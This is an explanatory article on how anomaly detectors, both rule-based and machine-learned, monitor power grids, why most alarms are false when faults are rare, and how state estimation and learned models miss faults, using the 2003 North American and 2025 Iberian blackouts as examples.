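# Machine-learning anomaly detectors in power grid operations and how they fail under novel conditions

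## How a power grid is monitored and how an anomaly detector is judged

An anomaly detector is software that reads measurements from a machine or a network and raises an alarm when they look wrong. In a power grid, the cause may be a short circuit on a line, a sensor with a stuck reading, or an intruder on the computers that open and close switches. Engineers write many of these detectors by hand, as lists of limits. Others, called learned detectors, learn what is normal or abnormal from training data. The grid is one example of an industrial control system, meaning the computers, sensors and actuators that run a physical process such as a substation, pipeline or water plant.

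When a detector fails to report a fault, operators keep running the system as if it were healthy, and problems they could have corrected one at a time accumulate. This happened in the blackout of August 14, 2003, which hit an area of about 50 million people in the United States and Ontario. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the alarm software at FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, stalled shortly after 14:14. The rest of the control system kept collecting valid data, but the control room received no further alarms. At 14:32 the neighbouring utility AEP phoned about an earlier, brief trip on a high-voltage line. FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report. Between 15:05 and 15:41 that line and two others touched overgrown trees and shut off, though none was carrying more than its emergency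 rating. Each loss pushed more power onto the lines that remained.

FirstEnergy's operators took more than 90 minutes to suspect the alarm software, although scores of routine alarms would have printed in that time on a typical day. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's grid reliability standards, reported this in its investigation, *August 14, 2003, Blackout*. Another line tripped at 16:05:57, and NERC concluded that the protection equipment of the day could hardly have stopped the cascade after that. FirstEnergy's alarms used fixed rules, and they failed because a program froze. A learned detector can also miss a fault while its software runs as designed, if the fault resembles the normal data in its training set or resembles none of the faults there.

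### From the sensor to the control room

Grid operators get most of their information through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which collects readings from remote equipment and carries operators' commands back to it. At each substation or power plant, a remote terminal unit gathers readings such as whether a breaker is open or closed, the voltage on a line, and the power flowing through it. A master station polls these units in turn and passes the readings to the energy management system, the suite of programs that operators work with. NASPI (2020), an initiative to spread faster grid measurement, puts the usual interval between readings at 4 to 6 seconds. Many utilities timestamp a reading only when it reaches the control centre, so two readings with the same timestamp may have been taken seconds apart.

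A phasor measurement unit, or PMU, measures voltage and current as phasors. Alternating current swings back and forth 50 or 60 times a second, and a phasor records the size of the swing and its phase, which is how far through its cycle the current is at a given instant. NASPI's *Synchrophasor Technology Fact Sheet* gives a typical rate of 30 to 60 records a second, each time-stamped to within a microsecond by a GPS clock. The common clock lets engineers compare the phase at two distant substations at the same instant. The difference grows with the power flowing from one to the other, so it directly measures how heavily the grid is loaded.

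The higher rate makes some faults visible for the first time. Readings taken every 4 seconds cannot resolve a swing that takes less than 8 seconds to complete, however large it is. ISO Newswire's *Synchrophasor technology data helping to ensure grid reliability* (2015) gives an example from New England, where PMUs recorded abnormal power oscillations that did not appear in the SCADA data. BPA (2016) describes control-room displays that show PMU data to operators at the Bonneville Power Administration, which runs transmission lines in the Pacific Northwest. The higher rate also produces more data than anyone can watch by eye. One PMU at 30 records a second produces about 2.6 million records a day, compared with 21,600 for a SCADA point read every 4 seconds.

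Raw readings also disagree with one another. Sensors drift, data arrive late, and some places have no sensor. Software called a state estimator combines redundant measurements with a model of the network to infer the grid's present state, which is the size and phase of the voltage at every bus (a junction where lines meet). From these voltages it computes the flow on every line, including unmeasured lines. It also helps expose bad readings, because a faulty sensor tends to leave a large residual, the difference between a measurement and the value calculated from the model. A second program, contingency analysis, starts from the estimated state, simulates the loss of one line or generator at a time, and checks whether the rest of the grid could carry the load.

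All of this depends on the model being right about which lines are in service. On the day of the 2003 blackout, the Midwest ISO (MISO), which coordinated reliability for FirstEnergy's region, had a model that still showed a line in service after it tripped at 14:02. The measured flows were correct but didn't match the model, so the estimator found no valid solution. Earlier that day, an analyst had switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes, fixed a similar error, and forgotten to switch the trigger back on before going to lunch. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that these two problems left MISO's estimator and contingency analysis effectively out of service from 12:15 to 16:04. Working tools would have shown MISO that FirstEnergy's grid could no longer withstand the loss of another element.

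Less serious outages of these tools are routine. NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)* (2021) counted 220 reported losses of energy management functions over the three years, with a median length of about an hour. In 103 of them, operators lost the state estimator or the contingency analysis. None led to a loss of generation, transmission lines or customer load. The yearly count fell from 88 to 58, partly because of how utilities interpreted a new reporting rule in 2019.

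Operators rely on alarms for most of these numbers instead of reading them directly. An energy management system has two basic types of alarm. A status alarm appears when a breaker or switch has changed position or is not in the position it should be in. A limit alarm appears when a measured quantity, such as the voltage on a line, has crossed a preset bound. Other rules check the data themselves. The guidance in NERC's *TOP-010-1*, a standard in force in British Columbia since October 2020, says these rules can look for values outside a prescribed range, readings that have not changed for too long, and numbers entered by hand over the telemetry. The standard also requires a monitor that notifies operators when the alarm processor fails, and this monitor must keep working if the processor stalls. FirstEnergy had no such monitor in 2003. It would have caught the frozen program, but it cannot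 catch a detector that is running normally and misjudging a fault.

### Who watches, and how quickly they must act

North American rules divide monitoring by function. Under NERC's *TOP-001-6*, a transmission operator monitors the lines and equipment in its own area and whatever it needs to see of its neighbours', while a balancing authority monitors the match between generation and demand. Reliability coordinators such as MISO oversee wider regions. Each transmission operator must ensure that a Real-time Assessment is done at least once every 30 minutes, to check present conditions and what would happen if something else failed. ReliabilityFirst's *Documenting Real-time Assessment Internal Controls* (2020), guidance from one of NERC's regional bodies, stresses that the assessment is a human judgement. It draws on the state estimator and contingency analysis, but must still be done when they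 are down. If the grid crosses a limit whose breach threatens the whole interconnection, the operator must bring it back within the time set for that limit.

Some faults develop too fast for people to respond, so digital relays, which can sample the grid up to a million times a second, open breakers automatically. In the blackout in Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025, the first major loss of generation came at 12:32:57. By 12:33:21, 24 seconds later, every alternating-current line from Spain to France and Morocco had disconnected, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), published by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators. Spanish operators switch shunt reactors, devices that lower a high voltage, by hand. At 12:32 about 58% of that capacity was in use, and operators could not switch on the rest in time.

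The first significant voltage swings appeared at about 10:30, two hours before the collapse. An alarm meant for human operators would have had to come during those two hours. ENTSO-E also describes the event as the first European blackout in which overvoltage drove the cascade, so the record of earlier blackouts contained no example of one.

Utilities monitor the computer network separately from the electricity. NERC's *CIP-015-1* requires the owners of the more important control systems to collect data on the traffic inside their protected networks, detect anomalous activity in it, and evaluate what they detect. FERC, the US energy regulator, approved the standard on June 26, 2025 (Public Utilities Fortnightly, *New Cybersecurity Monitoring Requirements*, 2025). The reasoning is that defences at the edge of a network do not stop an attacker who has already got past them. On FERC's orders,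 NERC is now drafting an extension of the standard to cover the systems that control electronic and physical access from outside the perimeter (NERC, 2025).

CIP-015-1 does not specify a technique. A utility can show compliance by using a documented baseline of normal traffic or some other method, so both hand-written and learned detectors qualify. The standard places this work in same-day operations and later assessment, whereas control room duties run in real time. The results usually go to security analysts rather than the operators running the grid.

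### A score and a threshold

An anomaly detector computes a score s(x) for each piece of data x, often a window of a few seconds or minutes, and raises an alarm if the score is greater than a threshold τ. Stranger data gets a higher score. For example, a simple voltage limit alarm uses the voltage as the score and the limit as the threshold. Detectors differ mainly in how they compute the score.

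An engineer writes a fixed rule by choosing a quantity to monitor and a limit for it, based on knowledge of the equipment. Anyone can read the rule and see why it raised an alarm, but it covers only the problems the engineer anticipated.

A supervised detector learns its score from labelled examples of both normal and abnormal data, or of different kinds of event. Alihodžić, Tuba and Tuba (2026), in *Cyber-Physical Anomaly Detection in IoT-Enabled Smart Grids Using Machine Learning*, trained one to tell attacks from natural events such as line faults, using public power-system recordings from Mississippi State University and Oak Ridge National Laboratory. A search procedure cut the inputs from 112 to an average of 27.4 over five runs, and the detector's test score rose slightly. But someone has to label the examples first, and real faults are rare. *Unsupervised Detection of Spatiotemporal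 Anomalies in PMU Data Using Transformer-Based BiGAN* (2025) describes labelled fault data as scarce and costly, and does without labels for that reason.

The alternative is a one-class detector, which trains only on data taken to be normal and flags departures from it. It needs no examples of faults and can, in principle, flag previously unseen ones. But if the training data contains an unnoticed fault, the detector may treat that fault as normal. It can also flag a harmless change as a fault if the training data did not include that change.

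Papers use these names inconsistently. The BiGAN paper calls learning from normal data "unsupervised". The review *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026) uses that word for finding hidden patterns in unlabelled data, chiefly by clustering, and reserves "semi-supervised" for methods that combine labelled and unlabelled learning. For any detector, the practical question is what its designers had to know about the faults beforehand.

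### Misses, false alarms and the scores built from them

Every window that a detector checks ends in one of four ways. If a real anomaly raises an alarm, that is a true positive (TP). If it raises none, that is a miss, or false negative (FN). An alarm when nothing is wrong is a false alarm, or false positive (FP), and silence when nothing is wrong is a true negative (TN). The usual measures are ratios of these counts:

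- Recall, the share of real anomalies that the detector catches = TP / (TP + FN)
- Precision, the share of alarms that correspond to real anomalies = TP / (TP + FP)
- False alarm rate, the share of normal windows that raise an alarm = FP / (FP + TN)
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low whenever either of them is low. A detector that raises an alarm on every window has perfect recall but almost no precision, so its F1 is close to zero, while an ordinary average of the two would be above one half. Alihodžić and colleagues report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class. Their macro-F1 rose from 0.912 to 0.921 when they used fewer inputs.

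They also report an area under the ROC curve (ROC-AUC) of 0.984, which is the probability that a randomly chosen event of one class scores higher than a randomly chosen event of the other. ROC-AUC uses no threshold. It measures how well the score separates the two classes, but not how many false alarms an operator would face in a week.

### Why rare events make most alarms false

Suppose a detector checks one window of data per minute for 30 days, or 43,200 windows in total, and exactly one contains a real anomaly. The detector has a recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%.

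The 43,199 normal windows produce about 432 false alarms, and the real anomaly produces 0.9 true alarms on average. Precision is therefore 0.9 / (0.9 + 432), or about 0.2%, which means roughly one alarm in 480 is real. Operators receive 14 false alarms a day. If each takes ten minutes to check, checking them takes more than two hours a day, and operators who see that many false alarms tend to stop taking alarms seriously.

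Better recall hardly helps. A detector that never missed would still have a precision of about 0.2%, because the false alarms come from the other 43,199 windows. For half of all alarms to be real, at the same recall, the false alarm rate would have to fall from one window in 100 to about one in 48,000. The general formula, with p for the share of windows that are anomalous, is:

precision = (recall × p) / (recall × p + false alarm rate × (1 − p))

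Because p depends on the grid and not on the detector, the same detector can score very differently on different data. On a test set that is half anomalies, the detector in the example has a precision of 98.9% and an F1 of 0.94. Over the month of operation, its F1 is 0.004. Accuracy, the share of windows judged correctly, is misleadingly high over the same month. The detector scores 99.0%, but a program that never raised an alarm would score 99.998%.

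Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also makes the detector miss more real anomalies. How many more depends on how much the scores of normal and abnormal data overlap. The table assumes that both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, spaced so that a false alarm rate of 1% corresponds to a recall of 90%, as in the example. Real scores seldom fit these curves so neatly, but raising the threshold generally still lowers both the false alarm rate and recall.

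| Threshold | False alarm rate | False alarms in 30 days | Chance of missing the anomaly | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 5% | 2,160 | 2% | 0.05% |
| As in the example | 1% | 432 | 10% | 0.2% |
| Higher | 0.1% | 43 | 30% | 1.6% |
| Higher still | 0.01% | 4 | 54% | 9.5% |
| Highest | 0.001% | 0.4 | 74% | 37% |

At four false alarms a month, which any control room could handle, this detector misses more than half of the anomalies. Which row to choose depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a wasted check. A utility may reasonably set a low threshold for a fault that could black out a city and a high one for a sensor that needs recalibrating. False alarms and misses can both be reduced at once only with a score that better separates normal cases from anomalies.

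Designers can also require two alarms in a row before they notify anyone. If false alarms occurred at random, this would cut them from 432 a month to about 4. In practice they cluster, because an unusual but harmless condition such as a heat wave or a maintenance outage lasts for many windows. The rule also delays each notification by a minute, which is longer than the 24 seconds the Iberian cascade lasted.

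## What counts as an anomaly

Suppose a 200 MW hydroelectric plant reports an output of zero. The sensor or its data link may have failed while the plant kept generating. The plant may have tripped, meaning its protection equipment disconnected it after a fault. An intruder may have shut it down or altered the report. Or operators may have stopped the plant so that engineers could inspect a tunnel for the first time in ten years.

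The word "anomaly" covers all four cases, but they call for different responses. The inspection needs no response, and a failed sensor needs a technician. If the plant has tripped, other generators must quickly make up the missing 200 MW. An intrusion needs security analysts, who may have to isolate the plant's computers before anyone trusts its readings again.

The cases differ in whether the grid has a problem and whether the readings are accurate. A measurement error is a false reading from a healthy grid, while an equipment fault is a real problem that the readings report accurately. An intrusion can affect both the grid and the readings, or neither if the intruder only copies files. In a harmless new condition, the grid is healthy and the readings are accurate, but the detector's model of normal operation is out of date.

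*Anomaly Detection with Machine Learning Algorithms in Large-Scale Power Grids* (Gillioz, Dubuis et al., 2026) lists three causes of anomalous data: faulty acquisition or transmission, a deception attack, and abnormal operation, such as a plant that suddenly disconnects or produces more than its rated capacity. The list omits harmless new conditions, which a detector will also encounter in use.

### Absolute and contextual anomalies

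An absolute anomaly lies far outside the normal data, whatever else is happening. Examples are a 300 MW reading from a 200 MW plant and a negative voltage magnitude. The negative magnitude is physically impossible, so simple checks remove it before the state estimator runs (Cooper, Bretas and Meyn, 2023, *Anomaly Detection in Power System State Estimation*).

A contextual anomaly is a value that is ordinary in itself but wrong given what the rest of the system is doing. *Anomaly Detection in Univariate Time-series* (2020) gives the example of a 35 °C temperature in Germany, which is normal in summer but an anomaly in winter.

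The hydro plant's zero is a contextual anomaly. Operators start and stop hydro plants to follow demand, so past data contain many hours of zero output. A limit on output alone can't flag the false zero without also flagging every night the plant is idle, so the detector has to use context. Zero is surprising at seven on a January evening when demand is near its peak, similar plants are running at full power and this one was producing 180 MW an hour earlier, but not at three in the morning when the other plants are idle too. For a nuclear plant, which runs at nearly constant output, zero would stand out with much less context.

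Gillioz and colleagues inserted false readings into simulated Swiss, Spanish and German data, and most of these readings fell well within the normal range. Some formed a sequence that rarely occurs in normal operation, such as a plant that runs, stops for an hour and runs again. Most formed no such sequence and could be detected only by comparing them with readings from the rest of the grid.

Whether a value counts as anomalous depends on which data the detector receives. *Unsupervised Feature Construction for Anomaly Detection in Time Series* (2025) gives an abnormal rise in a region's electricity use during a snowstorm or heat wave as an example of a contextual anomaly. Flagging the rise is reasonable if the detector receives only electricity data, but the rise may be about as large as expected once temperature is taken into account.

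### The residual test, step by step

Physical law supplies another kind of context, because the power that enters a junction must also leave it, apart from small losses. Suppose 100 MW flows into a junction, and 60 MW and 40 MW flow out on two lines. If the meter on the 40 MW line reads 55 MW, the measured outflows total 115 MW, which is 15 MW more than the inflow, and the readings are flagged.

Three meters are enough to show that something is wrong, but not which meter is at fault. The inflow might really be 115 MW. *Computing Critical k-tuples in Power Networks* (2012) describes bad data in such a group as data that "can be detected but not identified". A fourth meter at the far end of the 40 MW line settles the matter. The state estimator then applies the largest normalized residual test, which Jovicic and Hug (2020), in *Linear State Estimation and Bad Data Detection for Power Systems*,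 set out as follows:

1. Find the state x of the grid that best fits all the readings at once. The usual method minimises the sum of ((zᵢ − hᵢ(x)) / σᵢ)², where zᵢ is a reading, hᵢ(x) is the value the model gives for it in state x, and σᵢ is the typical error of that meter. Accurate meters therefore count for more.
2. Calculate each residual, zᵢ − hᵢ(x), in the best-fitting state.
3. Divide the size of each residual by the spread that ordinary meter noise would give it. The result is the normalized residual.
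4. Compare the largest normalized residual with a threshold, often 3.
5. If it exceeds the threshold, remove or correct that reading and start again. Stop when no normalized residual is above the threshold.

The table works through the example, assuming a typical error of 1 MW for every meter and no losses on the line.

| Meter | True flow (MW) | Reading (MW) | Best fit (MW) | Residual (MW) | Normalized residual |
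|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflow | 100 | 100 | 103 | −3 | 4.7 |
| First line | 60 | 60 | 57 | +3 | 4.7 |
| Second line, near end | 40 | 55 | 46 | +9 | 11.6 |
| Second line, far end | 40 | 40 | 46 | −6 | 7.7 |

All four values exceed 3, although three of the meters are correct, because the bad reading has pulled the best fit away from the good ones. This is why the test removes only the worst reading on each pass. Once the 55 is removed, the other three readings fit exactly and the test stops. *Normalized Deleted Residual Test for Identifying Interacting Bad Data* (Salehi Dobakhshari, Terzija and Azizi, 2022) reports that the test is still the most popular way to identify bad readings in practice, and that it works reliably when only one reading is bad.

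The test checks whether the readings agree with the model, not whether the grid is healthy. If the hydro plant's own meter reads zero while the meters on its outgoing line show 180 MW, the residual is large and exposes a false reading. If the plant really has tripped, the line meters also read zero. The readings then agree, so there is no residual, and other alarms have to report the loss of the plant.

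A large residual can also occur when the readings are correct but the model is wrong. Cooper and colleagues distinguish two such cases. In a topology error, such as MISO's in 2003, the model has the wrong lines in service. In a parameter error, it has the wrong electrical properties for a line, for instance because extreme weather has changed them. These properties can differ from the values in a utility's database by up to 30%, according to *System-wide Instrument Transformer Calibration and Line Parameter Estimation Using PMU Data* (Varghese and Pal, 2025).

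### Errors that leave no residual

Now suppose that all three meters at the junction read 10% high, showing 110 MW coming in and 66 MW and 44 MW going out. Since 66 + 44 = 110, the balance still holds and every residual is zero, so the test flags none of the three errors.

The research literature has established since 2009 that errors consistent with the model leave no residual. This applies to both intentional falsification and innocent faults. Engineers had known for longer that accidental errors could be consistent with one another and cause the test to give a wrong result. Salehi Dobakhshari and colleagues rework a textbook example with six meters, two of them wrong by the same amount. The two errors preserve the balance at one junction, and the largest normalized residual, 5.8, belongs to a meter that is working correctly.

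Adding an accurate meter does not always help the test find the faulty ones. If the fourth meter in the earlier example is accurate and reads 40 MW while the other three read 10% high, the best fit for that line is 42.4 MW. The accurate meter has the largest normalized residual, 3.1, compared with 2.1 for the faulty meter at the other end of the line. The test therefore discards the only correct reading, and the three faulty ones then agree perfectly.

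An error of ten per cent makes the arithmetic easy, but it is large for a real meter. The errors usually arise in instrument transformers, which scale high voltages and currents down to levels that meters can handle. Varghese and Pal cite a common accuracy class that allows a 0.5% error in magnitude. The transformers stand outdoors, and ageing and weather change their scaling. Varghese, Anguluri and Pal (2026) report in *A Constrained Formulation for Simultaneous Line Parameter Estimation and Instrument Transformer Calibration* that this drift occurs over weeks to months. A PMU takes millions of readings in that time, but averaging them does not remove the error, because it is nearly the same in neighbouring readings.

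The readings alone cannot reveal a scaling error, because the true value is also unknown. Correcting it requires a reference from outside the group. Utilities install more accurate meters, with errors of at most 0.15%, where electricity changes owners and the bill depends on the reading. Varghese and Pal's method starts from one such meter and corrects the connected meters outwards, line by line. Varghese and colleagues later used a pair, one for voltage and one for current. On a standard 118-bus test grid, correcting readings only in the highest-voltage part improved the state estimate by more than 20%.

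The test can also miss a single faulty meter. If no other measurement bears on the same quantity, the estimator has nothing to compare the reading with and fits it exactly, so its residual is always zero. *Measurement placement in electric power transmission and distribution grids* (2021) calls this a critical measurement and recommends placing meters so that there are none. Aghamolki, Miao and Fan (2018), in *SOCP Convex Relaxation-Based Simultaneous State Estimation and Bad Data Identification*, describe another weakness, the leverage measurement, which pulls the best fit so strongly towards itself that its error barely shows. One cause is a large weight in the calculation, so when engineers give more weight to a meter they trust, they also make its errors harder to find.

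### From unusual to harmful

All anomaly detection relies on the inference that an unusual-looking event is worth checking because harmful events tend to look unusual. This inference is weak if many harmless events look just as unusual, and it does not help find harmful events that look ordinary.

The solar eclipse of August 12, 2026 was unusual and harmless. ENTSO-E's *Transmission system operators prepare for solar eclipse to ensure secure system operation* (2026) forecast that under clear skies Europe would lose up to 9.7 GW of solar output during the evening. Red Eléctrica (2026), Spain's grid operator, expected a limited effect in Spain because solar output already falls at that hour and August demand peaks at another time. Portugal kept supply and demand balanced throughout, with hydro output reaching about 5 GW, according to REN's *Hydropower and natural gas ensure the stability of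 the power grid* (2026). A detector trained only on ordinary August evenings would have had no example of the drop in solar output or the response to it.

The operators, by contrast, knew the time of the eclipse in advance. ENTSO-E reports that control rooms received briefings and extra solar forecasts, and that operators avoided planned outages during those hours. The information that explains an unusual reading often comes from outside the measurements, such as from a weather forecast, a maintenance schedule or a list of tests. An entry in the outage calendar would explain the hydro plant's zero reading.

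When an unusual reading has a known cause, adjusting the expected value is better than switching off the alarm. If an eclipse is forecast to cut solar output by 2,000 MW and output falls by 3,000 MW, the other 1,000 MW still needs explaining. An operator who had muted the alarm would not be alerted to it.

Harmful events that look ordinary are harder to deal with because nothing prompts anyone to investigate. In 2003, FirstEnergy's lines were within their emergency ratings, but the trees near them were too tall. Electrical meters don't measure tree height, though a patrol along the lines could have found the problem. Similarly, more readings from the same meters wouldn't reveal the shared 10% error, because they would all contain it.

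Evidence from a source that does not share the fault helps here, such as a reference meter, a reading from the other end of the line, or a call from a neighbouring utility. If an intruder has only copied files, the evidence is in the records of network traffic and logins. Work orders are also useful, because a breaker command that looks routine to the control system may not match any of them.

Independent evidence is useful only if someone believes it over the screen, which FirstEnergy's operator did not do when AEP called. *New system trains good grid operators with bad data* (2006) describes how researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory set out to train operators on simulators that show faulty readings, much as pilots train for instrument failures. The researchers were surprised to learn from vendors that this training was not already standard.

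## How learned detectors decide

The residual test in a state estimator compares each reading with a value calculated from physical law. Most learned detectors make a similar comparison but get the expected value from past data. *Unified Taxonomy for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection using Deep Learning* (Alves, Pinho and Gouveia, 2026) reviews 409 papers on detectors built from multi-layer neural networks. The most common type learns to reproduce the readings it receives, and the next most common learns to forecast them. In both types, the anomaly score is the gap between the model's output and the actual readings. Other detectors score how rare the readings are, or learn directly from examples of faults and attacks. Each scoring method inherently gives some real anomalies a low score, even with more training data of the same kind.

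### Forecasting

A forecasting detector learns to predict a reading from earlier readings, other readings taken at the same time, or both. It needs only normal data for training. According to Alves and colleagues, forecasting is good at catching sudden changes.

Suppose an engineer trains a forecasting model for the 200 MW hydro plant described earlier. Every hour, the detector does the following:

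1. The model takes in the plant's output over the past 24 hours and the present output of the other plants.
2. From these it forecasts the plant's present output.
3. The detector subtracts the forecast from the meter reading and drops the sign. The result is the error, which serves as the score.
4. If the error is above the threshold, the detector raises an alarm.

To choose the threshold, the engineer runs the model on normal hours that were not in the training data. The errors on those hours have a standard deviation of 13 MW, and the engineer sets the threshold at three times that, or 39 MW. The table shows five invented cases.

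| What is happening | Forecast (MW) | Reading (MW) | Error (MW) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evening | 175 | 183 | 8 | Silence, correctly |
| The plant trips | 175 | 0 | 175 | Alarm, correctly |
| The plant stops for a planned inspection | 175 | 0 | 175 | False alarm |
| The plant produces 180 MW but its meter reads 30 MW low | 175 | 150 | 25 | Miss |
| At night, the plant produces 30 MW but its meter is stuck at zero | 25 | 0 | 25 | Miss |

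The trip and the inspection produce identical numbers, so no threshold can separate them. A threshold of 20 MW would catch the two misses, but if the errors follow a bell curve, about 12% of normal hours would also exceed it. That would cause three false alarms a day for this one plant, compared with about two a month at 39 MW.

A lasting fault can also corrupt the forecast. If the meter sticks at zero at 19:00, the forecast for 20:00 uses that false zero as part of the plant's recent history. If the forecast then drops to 20 MW, the error is only 20 MW and the alarm clears, although the meter is still broken. A reading that drifts slowly may never raise an alarm, because each false value helps make the next one look normal.

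The conventional threshold of three standard deviations suits errors that follow a bell curve, but real errors often have more extreme values. Some designers instead use the largest score in normal data as the threshold. Others fit a curve to the highest scores and calculate a level that new scores should rarely pass. In several papers, researchers try many thresholds on labelled data and keep the one with the best F1. Alves and colleagues point out that this gives an upper limit on performance, since a working detector needs its threshold before anyone has labelled the anomalies.

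### Supervised classification

A supervised detector typically outputs the probability that a new example is abnormal. If its training labels are good, it can also distinguish between types of anomaly, which a forecasting error alone can't do.

The weakness of a classifier trained on labelled anomalies is that the labels cover only the kinds of anomaly someone has collected. Suppose every abnormal example in the training data shows a plant falsely reporting zero or full output. A false report of half output resembles neither, and the classifier may well pass it as normal. A forecasting detector would flag it if half output were far enough from the forecast. *GeCos Replacing Experts* (Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) cites the common criticism that intrusion detectors trained on attack samples tend to recognise only known attacks.

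### Nine algorithms on three national grids

Gillioz and colleagues compared classification and forecasting on the same data. They used 20 years of synthetic hourly data for models of the Swiss, Spanish and German transmission grids. Demand in each country follows its historical daily, weekly and seasonal pattern. An optimisation program sets how much each plant generates, within the plant's capacity and yearly total.

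The researchers trained a separate detector for each of 33 plants. Ten were Swiss (all hydro), twelve were Spanish (nine hydro, one gas and two coal), and eleven were German (six gas and five coal). They concentrated on hydro because its output is erratic and hard to predict. In 10% of the hours, they replaced the plant's true output with a false one, which was zero if the plant was running above half its capacity and full power if it was running below half.

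Seven of the nine algorithms were classifiers:

- Naive Bayes, a simple baseline that assumes each input follows a bell curve
- k-nearest neighbours, which gives each hour the label of the most similar hours in the training data
- A support vector machine, which fits a boundary between normal and abnormal hours
- A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees
- Gradient-boosted trees, which add decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones
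- A multi-layer perceptron, a basic neural network
- An LSTM (long short-term memory), a larger neural network designed for sequences

The remaining two were forecasting versions of the perceptron and the LSTM. They predicted the plant's output and flagged an anomaly when the prediction error exceeded a threshold.

Gillioz and colleagues scored the detectors with F2, a variant of F1 that penalises misses more than false alarms:

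F2 = 5TP / (5TP + 4FN + FP)

The denominator of the F2 score counts a miss four times as much as a false alarm. With 100 real anomalies, a detector that misses 20 and raises no false alarms has an F2 of 0.83, while one that catches all 100 and raises 20 false alarms has an F2 of 0.96. The researchers chose this measure because they consider it crucial for an operator to detect every attack.

The LSTM, the perceptron and the boosted trees were the best classifiers, with no significant difference in F2. The LSTM missed fewer than 5% of the false readings, but up to 12% of its alarms were false. The other two missed more false readings, though typically fewer than 5% of their alarms were false. In a benchmark on a laptop, the boosted trees took 86 minutes to train and the perceptron took 7.

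Nearest neighbours did worst, behind even the naive Bayes baseline. Gillioz and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the anomalies are contextual, so an altered hour's closest match in the training data is often a normal hour. A successful detector has to learn how one plant's output depends on other plants' output and on its own recent past.

The two forecasting models came close to the best classifiers in F2, although predicting an output is harder than choosing between two labels. Their typical error was 6–7% of a plant's capacity, ranging from 2% to 16% across plants. The models learned to forecast without false readings, but the researchers used false readings to choose the thresholds, which they tuned for anomalies of at least 50 MW. The F2 scores therefore apply to a detector whose designers knew roughly what size of anomaly to look for.

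The perceptron forecast needed only a little context. Its error on the Swiss grid fell from around 20% of capacity to less than 10% when it received the plant's output from one hour earlier. More hours helped only slightly. Adding demand at every bus did not help, possibly because it added hundreds of inputs that made the useful ones harder to pick out. Gillioz and colleagues recommend using 24 hours of history for the plant itself and only the present output of other plants.

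Because the forecast relies on other plants, the researchers also tested what happens when those plants' readings are false. They took a forecasting model trained without such cases and falsified the readings of one, two or three other Swiss plants at the same time, trying every combination. The average F2 hardly changed. Most false readings had little effect on the forecast, and the effects of random combinations tended to cancel out. The worst combinations lowered the scores noticeably, and in those cases large forecasting errors became about 1.5 times as frequent with each additional false reading. The researchers think it unlikely that anyone would deliberately choose such combinations, since that would take detailed knowledge of the grid and access to particular plants.

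Accidental faults can also affect several inputs at once. Shinkle and Mahapatra (2024) report in *Online Detection of Power Grid Anomalies via Federated Learning* that corrupted and uncertain data had kept most wide-area applications of PMUs from automated use. The Swiss test covers wrong values at a few plants for one hour, but not a data link failure that removes a whole region's readings for a day.

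Detectors would probably score lower in a control room for other reasons too. Gillioz and colleagues drew their 34,944 test hours at random from the same 20 years as the training hours, so for the classifiers, about 96% of test hours have at least one neighbouring hour in the training data. The scores measure how well a detector fills gaps in a period it was trained on, not how well it would do in a later year with new plants or unusual weather. Each anomaly also followed a stretch of correct readings, so the study did not test whether a forecast stays reliable once the earlier readings it uses include false values.

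Precision also depends on the share of anomalies in the test, which is 10% here. With precision and recall both at 95%, a detector in this test raises a false alarm in about 0.56% of normal hours. At a plant with one real anomaly a year, the same rate would produce about 49 false alarms a year.

### Reconstruction

A reconstruction detector tries to reproduce a set of readings it is given, rather than predict a reading from other data. The usual model is an autoencoder, a neural network with a narrow middle. Its first half compresses the readings into a few numbers, and its second half expands those numbers to the original size. Training on normal data makes the output match the input as closely as possible. Because the middle is too narrow to hold every detail, the network has to rely on regularities in the data. Readings that break those regularities should be reproduced poorly, and the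 anomaly score is the average squared difference between input and output.

For example, two meters at opposite ends of a line with no losses always agree in normal data, at values between 0 and 200 MW. An autoencoder can compress each pair of readings into a single number, the shared flow. If the meters read 100 and 40, the closest pair it can return is 70 and 70. Each reading is off by 30, so the score is 900 and the detector raises an alarm.

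If both meters read 1,000 MW, the pair satisfies the learned rule that the meters agree, so a simple autoencoder returns 1,000 and 1,000, and the score is zero. In *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, Bouman and Heskes (2025) prove that autoencoders without non-linear steps always have such points, at any distance from the training data. They also found such points in more realistic networks. One network was trained on images of the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7. Its error was 0.014 on an artificial image that looked like none of those digits, and at least 8.47 on every training image.

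Bouman and Heskes searched for these failures on purpose, so their results don't show how often a real fault would trigger one. Only some networks had the failures, depending on their random starting values, and some failures came and went as training continued. They are therefore hard to rule out, especially since a network with such a gap can still perform well on normal data.

A fixed limit on line flow would immediately catch the two readings of 1,000 MW, so it is worth running simple rules alongside an autoencoder. The limit would not catch the shared 10% error described earlier, and neither would the autoencoder or the residual test.

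### Density estimation

A density model estimates how often each combination of readings occurs in normal data, and the detector flags combinations the model estimates to be rare. In *Graph-Augmented Normalizing Flows for Anomaly Detection of Multiple Time Series*, Dai and Chen (2022) of the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab describe an early application to real grid data. They trained a model on ten months of recordings from two US grids, one with 38 phasor measurement units (PMUs) and the other with 132. The model also learned which PMUs' readings depend on which others. Tested on a later month, it reached a ROC-AUC of 67.5% on the first grid and 70.6% on the second, where 50% is chance. The best of five other methods reached 63.7% and 61.9%.

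These scores are modest, but the experts' labels were noisy and incomplete, so some apparent false alarms may have been real events. The learned dependencies between PMUs also changed with the seasons. MIT News' *Using artificial intelligence to find anomalies hiding in massive datasets* (2022), published when the project was close to its end, describes a plan for the model to keep learning after deployment to adapt to such changes.

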